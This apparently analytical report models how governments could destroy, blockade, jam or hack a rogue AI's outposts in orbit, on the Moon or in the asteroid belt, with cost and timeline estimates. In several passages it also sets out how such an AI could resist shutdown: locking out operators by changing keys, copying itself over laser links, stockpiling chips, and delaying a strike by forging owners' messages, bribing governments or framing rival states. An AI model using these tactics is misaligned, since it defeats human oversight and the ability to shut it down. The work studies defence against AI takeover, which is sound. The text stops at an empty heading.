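Breaking up the weapon 10 km away would save a buried computer, but the debris would shred the panels above it. To protect the panels, the AI would need to hit the weapon hundreds of kilometres away. The weapon's path is less certain at that distance and a cloud of pellets would have to be much larger, so a guided interceptor would work better. An interceptor flying at 1 km/s to meet the weapon 1,000 km away would have to launch 20 minutes before the weapon is due, when the weapon is still 6,000 km away. The telescopes described above could detect the weapon that early, but nobody has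 publicly shown that a spacecraft can defend itself this way.

### China's test with Shiyan-33

The closest real event took place in late October 2026. China launched a missile from Earth and fired a projectile at it from a satellite called Shiyan-33, according to three people quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It isn't publicly known whether the projectile hit. Chinese state media had said the satellite was for experiments on the space environment, and China's defence ministry didn't respond to Reuters.

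Shiyan-33 is about the size of an SUV, with solar panels that span 10 m. In *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, Trevithick (2026) reports that commercial photographs show steerable thrusters and a ring that could have held a payload, but no obvious launcher. The satellite's path lines up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan on October 31, though nobody has confirmed a link.

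Reuters' first account, published in The Straits Times as *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026), described a weapon for attacking satellites and said it had left no dangerous debris. A source told ABC News that an explosive strike was therefore unlikely (*China tested space weapon in October*, 2026). However, the lack of debris doesn't rule out a hit, because most of the wreckage of a missile that never reached orbit would soon fall back to Earth.

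The accounts are good evidence that China can fire a projectile from orbit at a rising missile, but no evidence that it can hit one. A satellite that could hit a rising missile might protect an outpost in LEO against direct-ascent weapons. It could also attack rockets carrying other weapons into space.

### Golden Dome and the price of stopping launches

The United States wants a network of such interceptors for Golden Dome, its planned missile-defence system. The main difficulty is that satellites in LEO can't stay over one place. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for the US Congress, calculated that engaging ten long-range missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites between 300 and 500 km up, at $22 million each, according to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The interceptors would have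 to reach the missiles in the first three to five minutes, while their engines were burning. Each satellite would last only five years, so nearly 1,600 would need replacing every year. The interceptors would cost about $720 billion over 20 years, out of $1.2 trillion for the whole system.

CBO assumed two shots at each missile, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7,800 Space Interceptors*. The interceptor network would therefore need 390 satellites in orbit for every shot it could fire at the critical moment. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, CBO says even this network couldn't fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

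The Pentagon's own estimate is $185 billion, but the two figures may be for different plans. In *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*, Space Systems Command lists 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, and promises an initial capability in 2028. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) gives a longer schedule, with prototype flights from 2027, a final test against a missile in 2029 and purchases from 2030.

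The Pentagon hopes to finish Golden Dome in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). But the Pentagon asked for almost all of the 2027 money as one-off spending outside the normal budget, which Senate appropriators say threatens the programme. As of early December 2026, the US isn't publicly known to have tested an interceptor in orbit.

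Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that whoever had such a network could deny others access to space. This would be a rogue AI's most effective defence, since no weapon could leave the Earth. But covering any place on Earth takes "thousands and thousands of interceptors", Victoria Samson told Reuters, and "we have a long way to go before they're holding the whole planet hostage." An AI might need fewer than CBO's figures imply, since a rocket bound for orbit burns for eight or nine minutes, about twice as long as a long-range missile. People would see the fleet growing and could attack it before it was complete.

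Guarding one station is much cheaper than blockading the Earth, because the interceptors can orbit beside it. At CBO's price, 20 interceptors would cost $440 million. But they would have to hit a small, cool kill vehicle, which is a harder target than a rocket with its engine burning.

Private companies have started to buy protection too. In August 2026 Lonestar, an American company that stores data in space, agreed to pay the Polish startup Ares Shield up to $6 million to protect several satellites, according to *Polish startup Ares Shield hired to protect data center satellites* (Wall, 2026). Each of Ares Shield's modules combines sensors, software that classifies threats and a microwave emitter that can disable an approaching satellite's electronics.

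A microwave weapon should work better against a slow inspector satellite than against a missile. A 100 MW pulse from a dish 1 m wide would produce about 3,000 volts per metre at 1 km, enough to upset unshielded electronics. But a missile's kill vehicle travelling at 7.4 km/s covers that last kilometre in 0.14 seconds, so it would hit its target even if the pulse crashed its computer.

### The attacker's replies

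An attacker can make each interceptor less effective by splitting the weapon after the interceptor has launched. In the example above, the interceptor has to launch when the weapon is 6,000 km away. If the weapon divides into ten at 5,000 km, one interceptor is flying towards ten targets. A sideways push of 1 m/s at that point can send each piece to a site up to 1 km from the original aim point. The AI could respond with interceptors that also divide. Trevithick notes that the US developed such an interceptor, the "Multiple Kill Vehicle", but cancelled it.

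Sending more weapons helps the attacker even without this trick. If a defence stops 90% of incoming weapons, a single weapon has a 10% chance of getting through. With ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%, and with 22 it is 90%. Weapons that arrive together are harder to stop, because a laser or guidance radar can handle only so many targets at once. A weapon on the five-day path to the Moon and another that leaves almost three days later on the fast path could arrive within seconds of each other.

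Weapons can also coast cold, with their radios off and a shaded surface facing the outpost. At 100 K, that surface gives off about 160,000 times less infrared light at 8 micrometres than it would at 300 K. The camera and thrusters still have to warm up before the final approach, and a shield that keeps sunlight off the front works only from some directions. But a small, unseen burn early in the flight would make any path predicted from the launch wrong. A 1 m/s change in velocity seven months before arrival moves the weapon thousands of kilometres off that path, and a later burn can bring it back on target.

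A nuclear warhead would be even harder to defend against because it could explode when an interceptor came close. The AI would have to intercept it more than 760 km away just to keep its solar panels out of range.

### Which side gains with distance

In LEO the attacker has the advantage. Satellites there have minutes to respond, most can't move far in that time, and any guard satellites must already be in place. Satellites in GEO have hours, which is enough to make dodging useful if the attacker's tracking is poor.

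Greater distance favours the AI, provided it has working industry. Seven months is long enough to build interceptors, bury spares and move equipment, and the AI can use local material while the attacker must launch every tonne from the Earth. If a decoy or a laser defeats the first strike on a belt asteroid, the attacker may also have to wait more than a year for the next good launch window to send a redesigned weapon. Sending a second group of weapons a few days behind the first would help, because engineers could study the first group's pictures and send new instructions before the second arrived.

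A new outpost would gain much less from distance. With a few tonnes of machinery and no factory, it couldn't build interceptors however early it detected the weapon, and digging would probably be the best use of the time.

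## Cutting links and supplies without destroying the outpost

A new outpost that can't build interceptors probably can't make its own chips either, so people might stop it without firing anything. They could cut its links to Earth, stop launching its supplies and wait for its equipment to fail. This would create no debris, and governments could reverse most of it if they had misjudged the threat. But an AI that runs on the outpost's own computers needs no instructions from Earth, and hardware in space can keep working for many years.

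### What an outpost takes from the Earth

The table gives rough estimates of how soon each loss would impair an outpost. The estimates assume that the AI runs on board, that the lunar base still relies on deliveries, and that the self-sufficient site can make even its own chips.

| Supply | Who controls it | Data-centre satellite | Lunar base | Self-sufficient site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | The operator, unless the AI has locked it out | No harm | No harm | No harm |
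| Data | Owners of ground stations and relay networks | At once, if the AI works with people or copies on the Earth | The same | Little harm |
| Software | Developers, or the AI itself | Little harm | Little harm | No harm |
| Spare parts | Manufacturers and launch companies | None delivered today | Months to years | No harm |
| Chips | A few chip makers | None delivered today | Years | No harm |
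| Propellant | Launch companies | Years to decades | Months for cargo craft, never for the base itself | No harm |
| Launches | Launching states | No new satellites | Growth slows or stops at once | No harm |

Individual satellites already operate without deliveries, but maintaining a constellation requires launching replacements as they wear out. If each of the million satellites in SpaceX's planned Starmind network lasted five years, the company would have to launch about 550 a day to keep the network at full size.

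### Closing the ground stations

The simplest measure is to seize or switch off the stations that communicate with the outpost. They stand on land and depend on power lines and cables, so a government can usually send police to take one over. Before closing a station, its owner should use it to shut down any satellites that still accept commands, since that may be the last chance to do so.

A satellite 550 km up can communicate directly only with ground stations within about 2,500 km, for at most 12 minutes on each pass. Laser links between satellites remove that limit by letting the network send traffic down to any station that is still open. The lasers on recent Starlink satellites carry 100 to 200 gigabits a second over up to 5,400 km, according to *Fuel as Identity* (Birkel, Hamad and Steinhorst, 2026). An AI whose files came to 1 terabyte could copy itself across one such link in 80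 seconds or less. Even a home terminal sending 20 megabits a second could upload those files in under five days, and Starlink has millions of terminals.

A network's operator can also cut off users without touching the stations. On October 14, 2026, Ukrainian troops began reporting restrictions on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reports that the connection dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at a time and that the army cancelled some missions. Service was back the next morning.

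Elon Musk said that the US military, and ultimately the president, decide on any limits. An anonymous White House source said the administration had nothing to do with the disruption. Ukraine's president acknowledged that the disruption might have been a technical fault, so it isn't firm evidence of a deliberate cut-off. But the dispute is a bad sign for a crisis where somebody would have to order a shutdown within minutes.

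### Jamming radio links

Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise on the same frequency. Uplink jamming targets the receiver on a satellite and can affect all the satellite's users. Downlink jamming targets receivers on the ground, so it works only locally.

To match the strength of the genuine signal at the receiver, a jammer needs this many times the genuine transmitter's power:

(d_j / d_s)² / g

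Here d_j is the distance from the receiver to the jammer, d_s is the distance from the receiver to the genuine transmitter, and g is the receiving antenna's sensitivity in the jammer's direction, as a fraction of the antenna's maximum. The table assumes that both transmitters focus their beams equally well, and that g is 1 for a jammer inside the antenna's view and 1/1,000 for one outside it.

| Link | Position of the jammer | Power compared with the genuine transmitter |
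|---|---|---|
| Ground to a satellite 1,000 km away | Near the ground station | The same |
| Ground to a satellite 1,000 km away | On the ground, outside the antenna's view | 1,000 times |
| Satellite to a terminal 1,000 km away | 10 km from the terminal, to one side | A tenth |
| Earth to the Moon | On the Earth, in view | The same |
| Moon to a dish on the Earth | 10 km from the dish, to one side | Less than a millionth |
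| Between satellites 1,000 km apart | On the ground 1,000 km away, to one side | 1,000 times |
| Between lunar sites 10 km apart | On the Earth, in view | 1.5 billion times |

Jamming from the Earth could therefore disrupt radio contact between the Earth and an outpost, even one on the Moon, but not the links between the outpost's own buildings. The AI could still get short messages through by sending them slowly. At a thousandth of the normal data rate, the receiver collects a thousand times as much energy for each bit, so the noise matters much less.

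CSIS notes that communications return as soon as the jammer stops, so an attacker would have to keep jamming for as long as the outpost remained a threat. Jamming can also hinder the attacker. Aerospace Corporation's *Jamming* (2023) points out that interference with the control link can stop operators from sending commands, which would include an order to shut down.

The Secure World Foundation reports that the United States has 16 transportable jammers of one type, probably meant mainly for communications satellites in GEO. In December 2024 the US military also approved the first 11 of a smaller, remotely operated type, with funding for 160. A constellation in LEO would be harder to jam, because an average of about 440 Starlink satellites are above the horizon at any given place and time, all moving.

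### Why laser links are hard to jam

A laser beam is about 1,000 times narrower than a radio beam, according to *Laser Communications* (2025), a report by the US government's auditor, GAO. The receiver's field of view is also narrow. For the small terminal that Birkel and colleagues use as their example, it is only about 1.3 km wide at a distance of 1,000 km, and a jammer has to be inside it. When two satellites at the same height point their terminals at each other, a transmitter on the ground is far outside both fields of view.

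An attacker could instead put a spacecraft in the beam. Near the sending terminal the beam is narrow, only about 20 cm wide after 1 km, so even a small craft could block it. The difficulty is staying there. The beam follows a straight line while the satellites follow a curve, so the beam passes below their orbit. A blocker 1 km from one end of a 1,000 km link would sit about 72 m below the orbit, and a craft that low would drift ahead unless it kept thrusting outwards. The thrust needed is:

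3 × n² × d

Here n is the angle the satellites move through each second, in radians, and d is the distance below the orbit. For satellites 550 km up, this comes to 22.5 m/s of delta-v a day. Birkel and colleagues calculate that a very small satellite with 100 m/s of delta-v would run out of propellant in 4.4 days, and a large one with 2 km/s in 89 days.

That study was about an impostor that replaces the genuine signal, but a craft that only blocks the beam would be just as hard to keep in position. Blocking one link would also achieve little, because a network can route its data around the break. Isolating 1,000 satellites with four links each would take about 2,000 blockers, and a craft able to get that close could ram the satellite instead.

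Laser links to the ground are easier to cut, because clouds can block them and humans can seize the terminals as easily as any other ground station.

### Cyber attack

The best-known precedent is the attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how an intruder got into the part of the ground network that managed customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory, knocking tens of thousands of them offline in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Viasat found no evidence that the satellite was involved. The modems weren't permanently damaged, but the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was often the quickest way to restore service.

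Cyber operations against the space sector are common. Samson and Brett count 161, aimed at 72 organisations, in the war between Russia and Ukraine from February 2022 to March 2025. This is good evidence that attackers can disrupt space services run by people, but much weaker evidence about an outpost run by an AI, because the Viasat attack worked by sending commands that the modems were built to accept.

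An AI in control of its own software could change the keys and ignore every command from outside. An attacker might still get in through its receivers, since some program has to process whatever they pick up. The AI could reduce that risk by accepting only short messages in a fixed format from its own copies. It could remove the risk by turning the receivers off, but that would cut its own links, which is part of what the attacker wanted.

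If a rogue AI stole all the keys to a satellite constellation, the operators couldn't regain exclusive control by sending new ones. Engineers install a satellite's first keys before launch and encrypt each later key under the earlier ones. According to an industry analysis cited by Birkel and colleagues, operators can never again shut out an attacker who has learned all the keys.

A physical switch might disable an outpost without destroying it. Many spacecraft have circuits that carry out a few emergency commands without going through the main computer. A circuit like this could cut the power to an orbital data centre whatever its software did, as long as people had built it in before launch and kept its keys secret. The AI would need robots on site to remove the switch, which it might have at a lunar base.

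### Refusing launches

A government can stop a rocket most easily while it is still on the ground, because it is at a known site and needs people, propellant and permission to launch. Creating debris to block launches would be far less reliable. Only the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and Europe have rockets that can put more than 5 tonnes into orbit, although several other countries can launch smaller loads.

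All of them would have to cooperate. In December 2017 the FCC refused to license four tiny satellites from the American startup Swarm because it doubted that anyone could track them. Swarm launched them from India the next month anyway, as ARRL's *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case* (2019) recounts. The FCC began investigating in March, after reports of the launch had emerged, and the company paid $900,000, but a fine after launch would be useless against a rogue AI.

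Each delivery would matter much more if it came on a big rocket. Based on the masses used earlier, the computer racks, solar panels and radiators for a 1 MW site weigh about 28 tonnes, so a single 100-tonne delivery to orbit could carry the main equipment for about 3.5 MW of computing.

Inspectors would have little legal authority. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) explains that the treaty lets states ask to observe each other's launches, but only under voluntary agreements. It provides for reciprocal inspection of sites on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not of objects in Earth orbit. One reason is that American officials in the 1960s feared that foreign inspectors would expose their secret spy satellites. President Kennedy overruled advisers who opposed any ban on nuclear weapons in space, and accepted a ban without inspections. Governments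 still launch secret satellites, so they would probably raise the same objection again.

Inspecting launches for a rogue AI's equipment would also be harder than inspecting them for nuclear weapons. Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) lists launch-site inspections and radiation detectors among the options for finding a nuclear weapon, and concludes that no single method is likely to be enough. Chips don't give off telltale radiation, and those meant for a rogue AI look the same as those meant for an ordinary data centre. The AI could also launch blank computers and send up its software afterwards. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* suggests more thorough payload inspection to stop rogue actors from carrying debris into orbit, but inspectors would recognise debris more easily than a rogue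 AI's chips. Against an AI, governments might do better to halt all launches carrying large computers, or all launches, until they had dealt with the outpost.

### How long the hardware would last

Some equipment in space has lasted far longer than its designers planned. The American imaging satellite Landsat 5 had a design life of three years but sent back pictures for almost 29. Instruments that Apollo 12 left on the Moon in 1969 worked for nearly eight years, until NASA switched them off. Both lasted unusually long, and neither had to run modern AI chips at full power.

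Chips in data centres on the Earth fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it reported 220 interruptions in 54 days from faulty chips or their memory. That is about 9% of the chips a year if each fault was permanent, which some probably weren't. Forethought's figure of 38% extra equipment over five years implies losses of about 6% a year in orbit, if operators launch all the spares at the start. At a constant yearly failure rate f, the share still working after t years is:

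(1 − f)^t

| Time without new chips | Working at 6% failures a year | Working at 9% failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 94% | 91% |
| 5 years | 73% | 62% |
| 10 years | 54% | 39% |
| 20 years | 29% | 15% |

An AI that could run on a tenth of its original chips would have enough of them for roughly 24 to 37 years. The real time could be much shorter, because radiation damage builds up and the failure of one pump or power unit can stop a whole satellite. But robots at a lunar base could repair machines with parts from dead ones, and the AI could run its chips more slowly and keep some switched off as spares.

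Running out of propellant wouldn't bring a satellite down quickly either. At 550 km, an object with as much mass for its area as the heavy fragments described earlier needs only about 5 m/s of delta-v a year to make up for drag. Birkel and colleagues give 500 m/s as a typical supply for a small satellite, enough to offset that drag for a century if the satellite used it for nothing else. A 10-tonne data centre with 1,000 square metres of panels would come down sooner, in about a year and a half, if it lost control and tumbled. But while the AI kept control in a dawn-dusk orbit, drag would be low because the panels would stay edge-on to the direction of travel as they faced the Sun.

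A blockade would take years to shut down an existing outpost, but it could stop one from growing within days if every large part came from the Earth. That advantage shrinks as the outpost learns to make things itself. If it makes a share s of its new equipment by mass, each tonne delivered lets it add this many tonnes in total:

1 / (1 − s)

If an outpost can make 50% of the mass it needs to grow, a stockpile of 100 tonnes of imported parts supports only 200 tonnes of growth. At 90% it supports 1,000 tonnes, and at 99% it supports 10,000. Chips are light and extremely hard to make, so an AI that expected a blockade would probably stockpile them first and make its own panels, radiators and metal structures. If governments waited until the outpost could make those parts, they might have to maintain the blockade for decades, and it would have no effect once the outpost could make chips too.

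## How long a strike takes to prepare

If a blockade came too late to stop an outpost, governments would have to consider a strike, which could take weeks to years to prepare. They would first have to establish what the outpost is and who controls it, a step called attribution, and then decide to attack. Engineers would have to adapt an existing weapon or design and build a new one, launch it, and check that it works in space. The slowest part would probably be the political steps if suitable missiles were in stock, or building a weapon if the target were distant and none was ready.

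### Adapting a missile in six weeks

The best-documented case is Operation Burnt Frost, in which the US Navy shot down USA-193, a failed American spy satellite, in February 2008. The satellite carried about 450 kg of toxic hydrazine fuel, and officials feared the tank would reach the ground intact. Day's *Burning Frost, the view from the ground* draws on an account by Nicholas Johnson, then NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris. The table combines its dates with others from Sandia Lab News' *Hitting a bullet with a bullet* (2026) and the Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*.

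| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 14, 2006 | The satellite launches, and controllers soon lose contact |
| Early December 2007 | The agency that owns it asks the military about reducing the risk |
| January 8, 2008 | President Bush hears the options |
| January 11 | The Missile Defense Agency asks Sandia National Laboratories for an aim point within nine days |
| February 12 | Bush gives the go-ahead |
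| February 20, about 1 pm | Defense Secretary Gates approves the shot |
| February 20, 10:26 pm | A cruiser fires one missile, which hits about four minutes later |

The shot came 43 days after Bush's briefing and about 11 weeks after the first request to the military. Engineers started work before the final order. Antonelli explains in *Dahlgren’s Joint Government/National Laboratory/Industry Team Makes History in Satellite Shootdown* that the satellite was higher, faster and colder than the missiles the system had hit before. Programmers rewrote hundreds of lines of code, the manufacturer modified three missiles, and instructors trained the crews of three ships. Grego (2011) notes in *The AntiSatellite Capability of the Phased Adaptive Approach Missile Defense System* that the interception needed only software changes and that any of 21 ships could have carried it out.

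The engineering may have taken less than six weeks. The general in charge waited until the space shuttle Atlantis landed on the morning of February 20. Even then, the Navy could fire for only "tens of seconds" a day, according to Gilmore (2008), in *Pentagon Opens Window of Time to Shoot Down Satellite*.

But the team started with a working weapon that had hit 13 of 15 test missiles. The programme's director said the job would have been impossible without the existing ships, test sites and trained people. The US also owned the satellite, so nobody had to work out what it was or whether it was hostile.

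### Launching within a day

The US Space Force has practised launching satellites at short notice in a series of exercises called Victus. These exercises are relevant to launching a co-orbital weapon, or a scout to inspect a suspicious satellite.

In the first, Victus Nox (September 2023), contractors waited on standby with a finished satellite. After the alert, they took 58 hours to move it to the launch site and prepare it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Victus Haze’ Responsive Space Mission Pushed to 2026 by Rocket Anomaly*. The rocket lifted off 27 hours after the final order.

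Victus Haze beat that in June 2026. Rocket Lab, the launch company, went on alert in less than 48 hours and later received an order to launch into an orbit it hadn't known beforehand, according to Space Systems Command's *US Space Force demonstrates responsive launch for VICTUS HAZE mission* (2026). It launched 16 hours and 42 minutes after the order, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. It also met a requirement to have the satellite working within 72 hours, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Rocket Lab Completes Space Force Victus Haze Tactically Responsive Space Mission* (2026).

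These are good measurements of launch and checkout, but the timing began only after the company had built the satellite and the rocket. A rocket fault had already delayed the exercise to 2026. Rocket Lab's Electron is also small, carrying about 300 kg to LEO, and nobody has launched a Falcon Heavy at a day's notice.

### Building for deep space

Spacecraft for deep space typically take three to five years from approval to launch, and at least five if they must stop at an asteroid, according to Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025), in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*. DART launched 39 months after approval of its final design, which is within that range.

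Barbee and colleagues planned missions to the asteroid 2024 YR4 in case it was heading for the Moon. In the 28-month flight mentioned earlier, an impactor of about 9 tonnes would launch in April 2030. Engineers would have had to start work on it in late 2025, nearly seven years before it hit the asteroid.

No rapid-response spacecraft exists, but they also calculated that one ready when astronomers discovered the asteroid in December 2024 would have waited about 11 months for a launch window and reached the asteroid more than two years after the discovery.

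Another option is to redirect a spacecraft already in flight. NASA's OSIRIS-APEX could fly past the asteroid 2024 YR4 at 9.9 km/s in November 2028 after a burn of only 1 m/s in June 2027, but it would have to give up its planned rendezvous with another asteroid, Apophis. At that speed, a science probe could serve as an improvised weapon. However, OSIRIS-APEX was designed to approach asteroids slowly, and Barbee and colleagues warn that it might struggle to find and steer towards a 60 m target.

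In NASA's exercise with an imaginary asteroid, mentioned earlier, the agency's centre for near-Earth object studies (CNEOS) rated each mission option by whether engineers could build the spacecraft on a standard schedule or would have to finish about one year or more than two years sooner. The earliest option was only about half a year away.

### Keeping spacecraft ready

A government could save years by building the weapon in advance. Experts at a 2022 workshop agreed that studying a newly found object up close requires a response within a few months, according to NASA (2023). The workshop's final report, *Enabling Fast Response Missions to Near-Earth Objects* (Donitz, Bell and Brown, 2024), compares storing spacecraft on the ground with storing them in space. Spacecraft on the ground cost little to maintain, and engineers can adapt them once they know the target. Spacecraft in space can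 share cheap launches and do science while they wait.

A single spacecraft waiting in space has limited reach because it has no launch rocket to push it when a target appears. *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense* (Chabot, Atchison and colleagues, 2025) found that a spacecraft with its own launch could reach more than 90% of potentially threatening asteroids, if it could fly for up to 2.5 years and pass its target at up to 25 km/s. A single spacecraft already in space could not reach that many. The paper didn't assess a fleet stored in space.

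The paper's design covers encounters only out to twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, just short of the main belt. The paper repeats the planetary defence saying "you don't pick the asteroid — the asteroid picks you". A rogue AI could choose an asteroid that the stored weapons couldn't reach.

Storage also has drawbacks. *Past and Future Comet Missions* (2022) lists ageing technology, parts that degrade in orbit, and the need to keep a small team employed for years with little to do. NASA's two Janus probes have been in storage, partly dismantled, since they lost their planned launch. Barbee and colleagues found that the probes could launch in June 2028 and pass 2024 YR4 four months later, but nobody had worked out how long reassembly would take. The European Space Agency's Comet Interceptor should test waiting in space. According to *Intercepting Interstellar Objects* (Cowing, 2025),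 it is due to launch in 2028 or 2029, before anyone has chosen its target.

Two American companies claim they could respond much faster. In *The Future of War*, Gialich says AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, can build a deep-space craft in under ten months, fit it to a rocket in about one, and reach cislunar space a week after launch. If one of its craft were already nearby, the response would take days. AstroForge lost contact with its first deep-space craft, Odin, soon after launch in 2025, so these figures need a demonstration. Advanced Space (2026) claims, based on a feasibility study, that it could send a craft past an asteroid within "weeks to months of callup". The navigation in that study would bring the craft within 25 km of its aim point, which is close enough to take pictures, but a strike would need much more accurate steering.

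### Proving that an outpost is hostile

Establishing that a rogue AI controls an outpost could take hours or years. If an operator lost control of its own satellites and said so, governments would have strong evidence almost at once. An outpost disguised as a mine would be much harder to expose, because investigators would have to show both what the site was doing and that no human controlled it.

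Even a piece of junk can take years to identify. Gialich describes an object that astronomers spotted in 2015 and didn't firmly identify for nearly seven years. They first took it for part of a Falcon 9, then matched its spectrum to a Chinese rocket stage, though China disputed this. It hit the far side of the Moon in March 2022. Governments would have identified it faster if they had thought it was dangerous, but a rogue AI would be trying to mislead them.

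Governments could start building spacecraft before they had proof of a threat. Barbee and colleagues suggested doing this for the asteroid 2024 YR4, with points at which NASA could cancel the work or use the spacecraft for something else. They expected Webb telescope observations in early 2026 to change the odds of a lunar impact without settling the question, but de Wit and colleagues ruled the impact out about two years before ground telescopes could see the asteroid again. If NASA had started building, it could have stopped then. Preparing to strike an outpost because of a false alarm would also waste money, but carrying out a mistaken strike might start a war.

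### Who could order a strike

In 2008 the US president and defence secretary could authorise shooting down a satellite without foreign consent because it was American. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, and nothing in the treaty changes that if an AI seizes the object. It would therefore be simplest for that state to carry out the strike or invite another state to do so. Without its consent, an attacker would probably claim self-defence, but it is unclear how that applies to an AI that no state controls. The UN Security Council could authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision.

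*2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) describes a fictional scenario in which governments never sent nuclear devices to an approaching asteroid because of a controversy "that was not resolved in time". Only three of the six impactors in the scenario worked. The organisers invented these events, so they are evidence of what experts think could go wrong, but not of how often it would.

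Rival states could also mistake a strike for an attack on themselves. Goswami warns in *Seizing the Orbital High Ground* that interference with missile-warning satellites could look like preparation for a nuclear first strike. An outpost might orbit near such satellites, and a missile aimed at it could at first resemble one aimed at a country. In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, although Norway had announced the launch.

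The US announced the 2008 interception six days in advance, partly to prevent misunderstanding. Russia and China still criticised it. A public announcement of a strike on the AI would give it time to move its satellites or copy itself elsewhere. Warning a few governments privately would reduce this risk, provided the AI couldn't read the messages.

### How the AI could delay agreement

The AI wouldn't have to convince everyone it was harmless. It could forge messages from the outpost's supposed owners, blame a software fault, or promise to shut down next week. It could offer one government valuable technology and give another false evidence that a rival had built the outpost. It could also fake signs of hostility at a legitimate site to get one state to attack another's property.

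Governments could make this harder by agreeing beforehand on what would count as proof, though no such agreement exists. For example, they might treat an outpost as hostile if it ignored a verified shutdown command and its owner refused an inspection within a fixed time. Each government would need its own sensors and a way to confirm messages in person.

### Three timelines

The table compares a missile shot at a satellite in LEO, a strike on the Moon with a rocket and spacecraft built for other purposes, and a strike on the main belt by a country that starts with no weapon. Each case allows four weeks for attribution and two for the decision. Both figures are guesses, since nobody has faced this decision.

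| Step | Real example | LEO, missile in stock | Moon, borrowed craft | Main belt, from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Nearly 7 years for the lost rocket stage | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Decision | 5 weeks for USA-193 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Design or adaptation | Up to 6 weeks for USA-193 | 1 week | 6 months | 4 years, including building |
| Building | 3 to 5 years for deep space, including design | None | None | Included above |
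| Launch | 17 to 27 hours after the order for Victus | A few days to position a ship, during the other steps | 1 month | 8 months, the average wait for a window |
| Checkout | Up to 72 hours for Victus Haze | None | During the flight | During the flight |
| Flight | 4 minutes for USA-193 | Minutes | 2 to 5 days | 7.5 to 15 months |
| **Total** | | **About 7 weeks** | **About 8.5 months** | **5.4 to 6 years** |

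In LEO, attribution and the decision to strike take six of the seven weeks. The remaining week, for adaptation, assumes that the military has kept suitable software. The Navy undid the changes to its ships and missiles after 2008. Repeating that six-week adaptation would raise the total to 12 weeks, unless engineers started at the first suspicion.

For a strike on the Moon, adapting the spacecraft takes most of the preparation time. Six months is a rough estimate for this step, between the six weeks that software changes took in 2008 and the ten months AstroForge claims for a new craft. The work could easily take longer, since NASA's LCROSS took just over three years from selection to launch, even though its projectile was an empty rocket stage. The government would also have to take over a large rocket meant for another customer. If a suitable weapon were already in storage, the total would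 fall to under three months.

Designing and building a weapon to strike the main asteroid belt takes about four years. If the weapon were already built, the strike would take between 1.4 and 2 years in total, most of it spent waiting for a launch window and flying. A political delay of a few weeks would usually matter little while engineers were still building the weapon, but if it made a finished weapon miss its launch window, it could delay the strike by another 15 months.

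### What AI-assisted engineering could shorten

AI could help most with software, simulation and design. In 2008 a team of six at Sandia ran hundreds of impact simulations on every processor of one of the world's fastest supercomputers. A rack of current processors could probably do the same calculations faster, and AI could write and check much of the new code.

The overall gain depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If it makes a share a of the work k times faster, a project that used to take time T now takes:

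T × (1 − a + a/k)

If design, software and analysis make up 40% of a four-year project and AI does them ten times faster, the project would still take about 2.6 years. Even if that work took no time, the project would take 2.4 years. Robots might speed up manufacturing too, but engineers would still have to wait for parts, shake the spacecraft to imitate a launch, and test it for days or weeks in a vacuum chamber. Skipping tests would save time but cause more failures, so the attacker would need to build spares. AI can find better flight paths, but it can't change when the planets line up.

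Attribution might also go faster, since AI could search telescope records and computer logs for signs of an outpost. But governments would have to be sure that the rogue AI hadn't compromised the systems doing the searching or designing the weapon. Having people check that work independently would use up some of the time saved.

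## How long a strike would remain a real option

The outpost keeps growing while governments prepare a strike and while the weapon is in flight. If it doubles in size every five years, it will still be roughly the size the weapon's designers planned for when the weapon arrives months later. If it doubles every month, it could be hundreds of times larger by then. Nobody has built an outpost that grows by itself, so its growth rate is the most uncertain number in the calculation.

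### Growth during the response time

An outpost with a doubling time T grows during a response time R by a factor of:

2^(R/T)

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 years | 100 tonnes of equipment becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.5 times | 150 tonnes |
| 1 year | 8 times | 800 tonnes |
| 1 month | 69 billion times | 6.9 trillion tonnes |

The formula breaks down in the last row. A 500 m asteroid weighs about 160 million tonnes, so an outpost that started with 100 tonnes would use it all up in 21 months. But even seven months of growth at that rate would turn one site into 128.

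A rogue AI could expand by enlarging one site or by building many small ones. A single large site is easier to find and hit, so an AI that expected an attack would probably spread out. The calculations below assume that the number of sites doubles each time the amount of equipment does, and that every site is self-sufficient.

### Destroying every site

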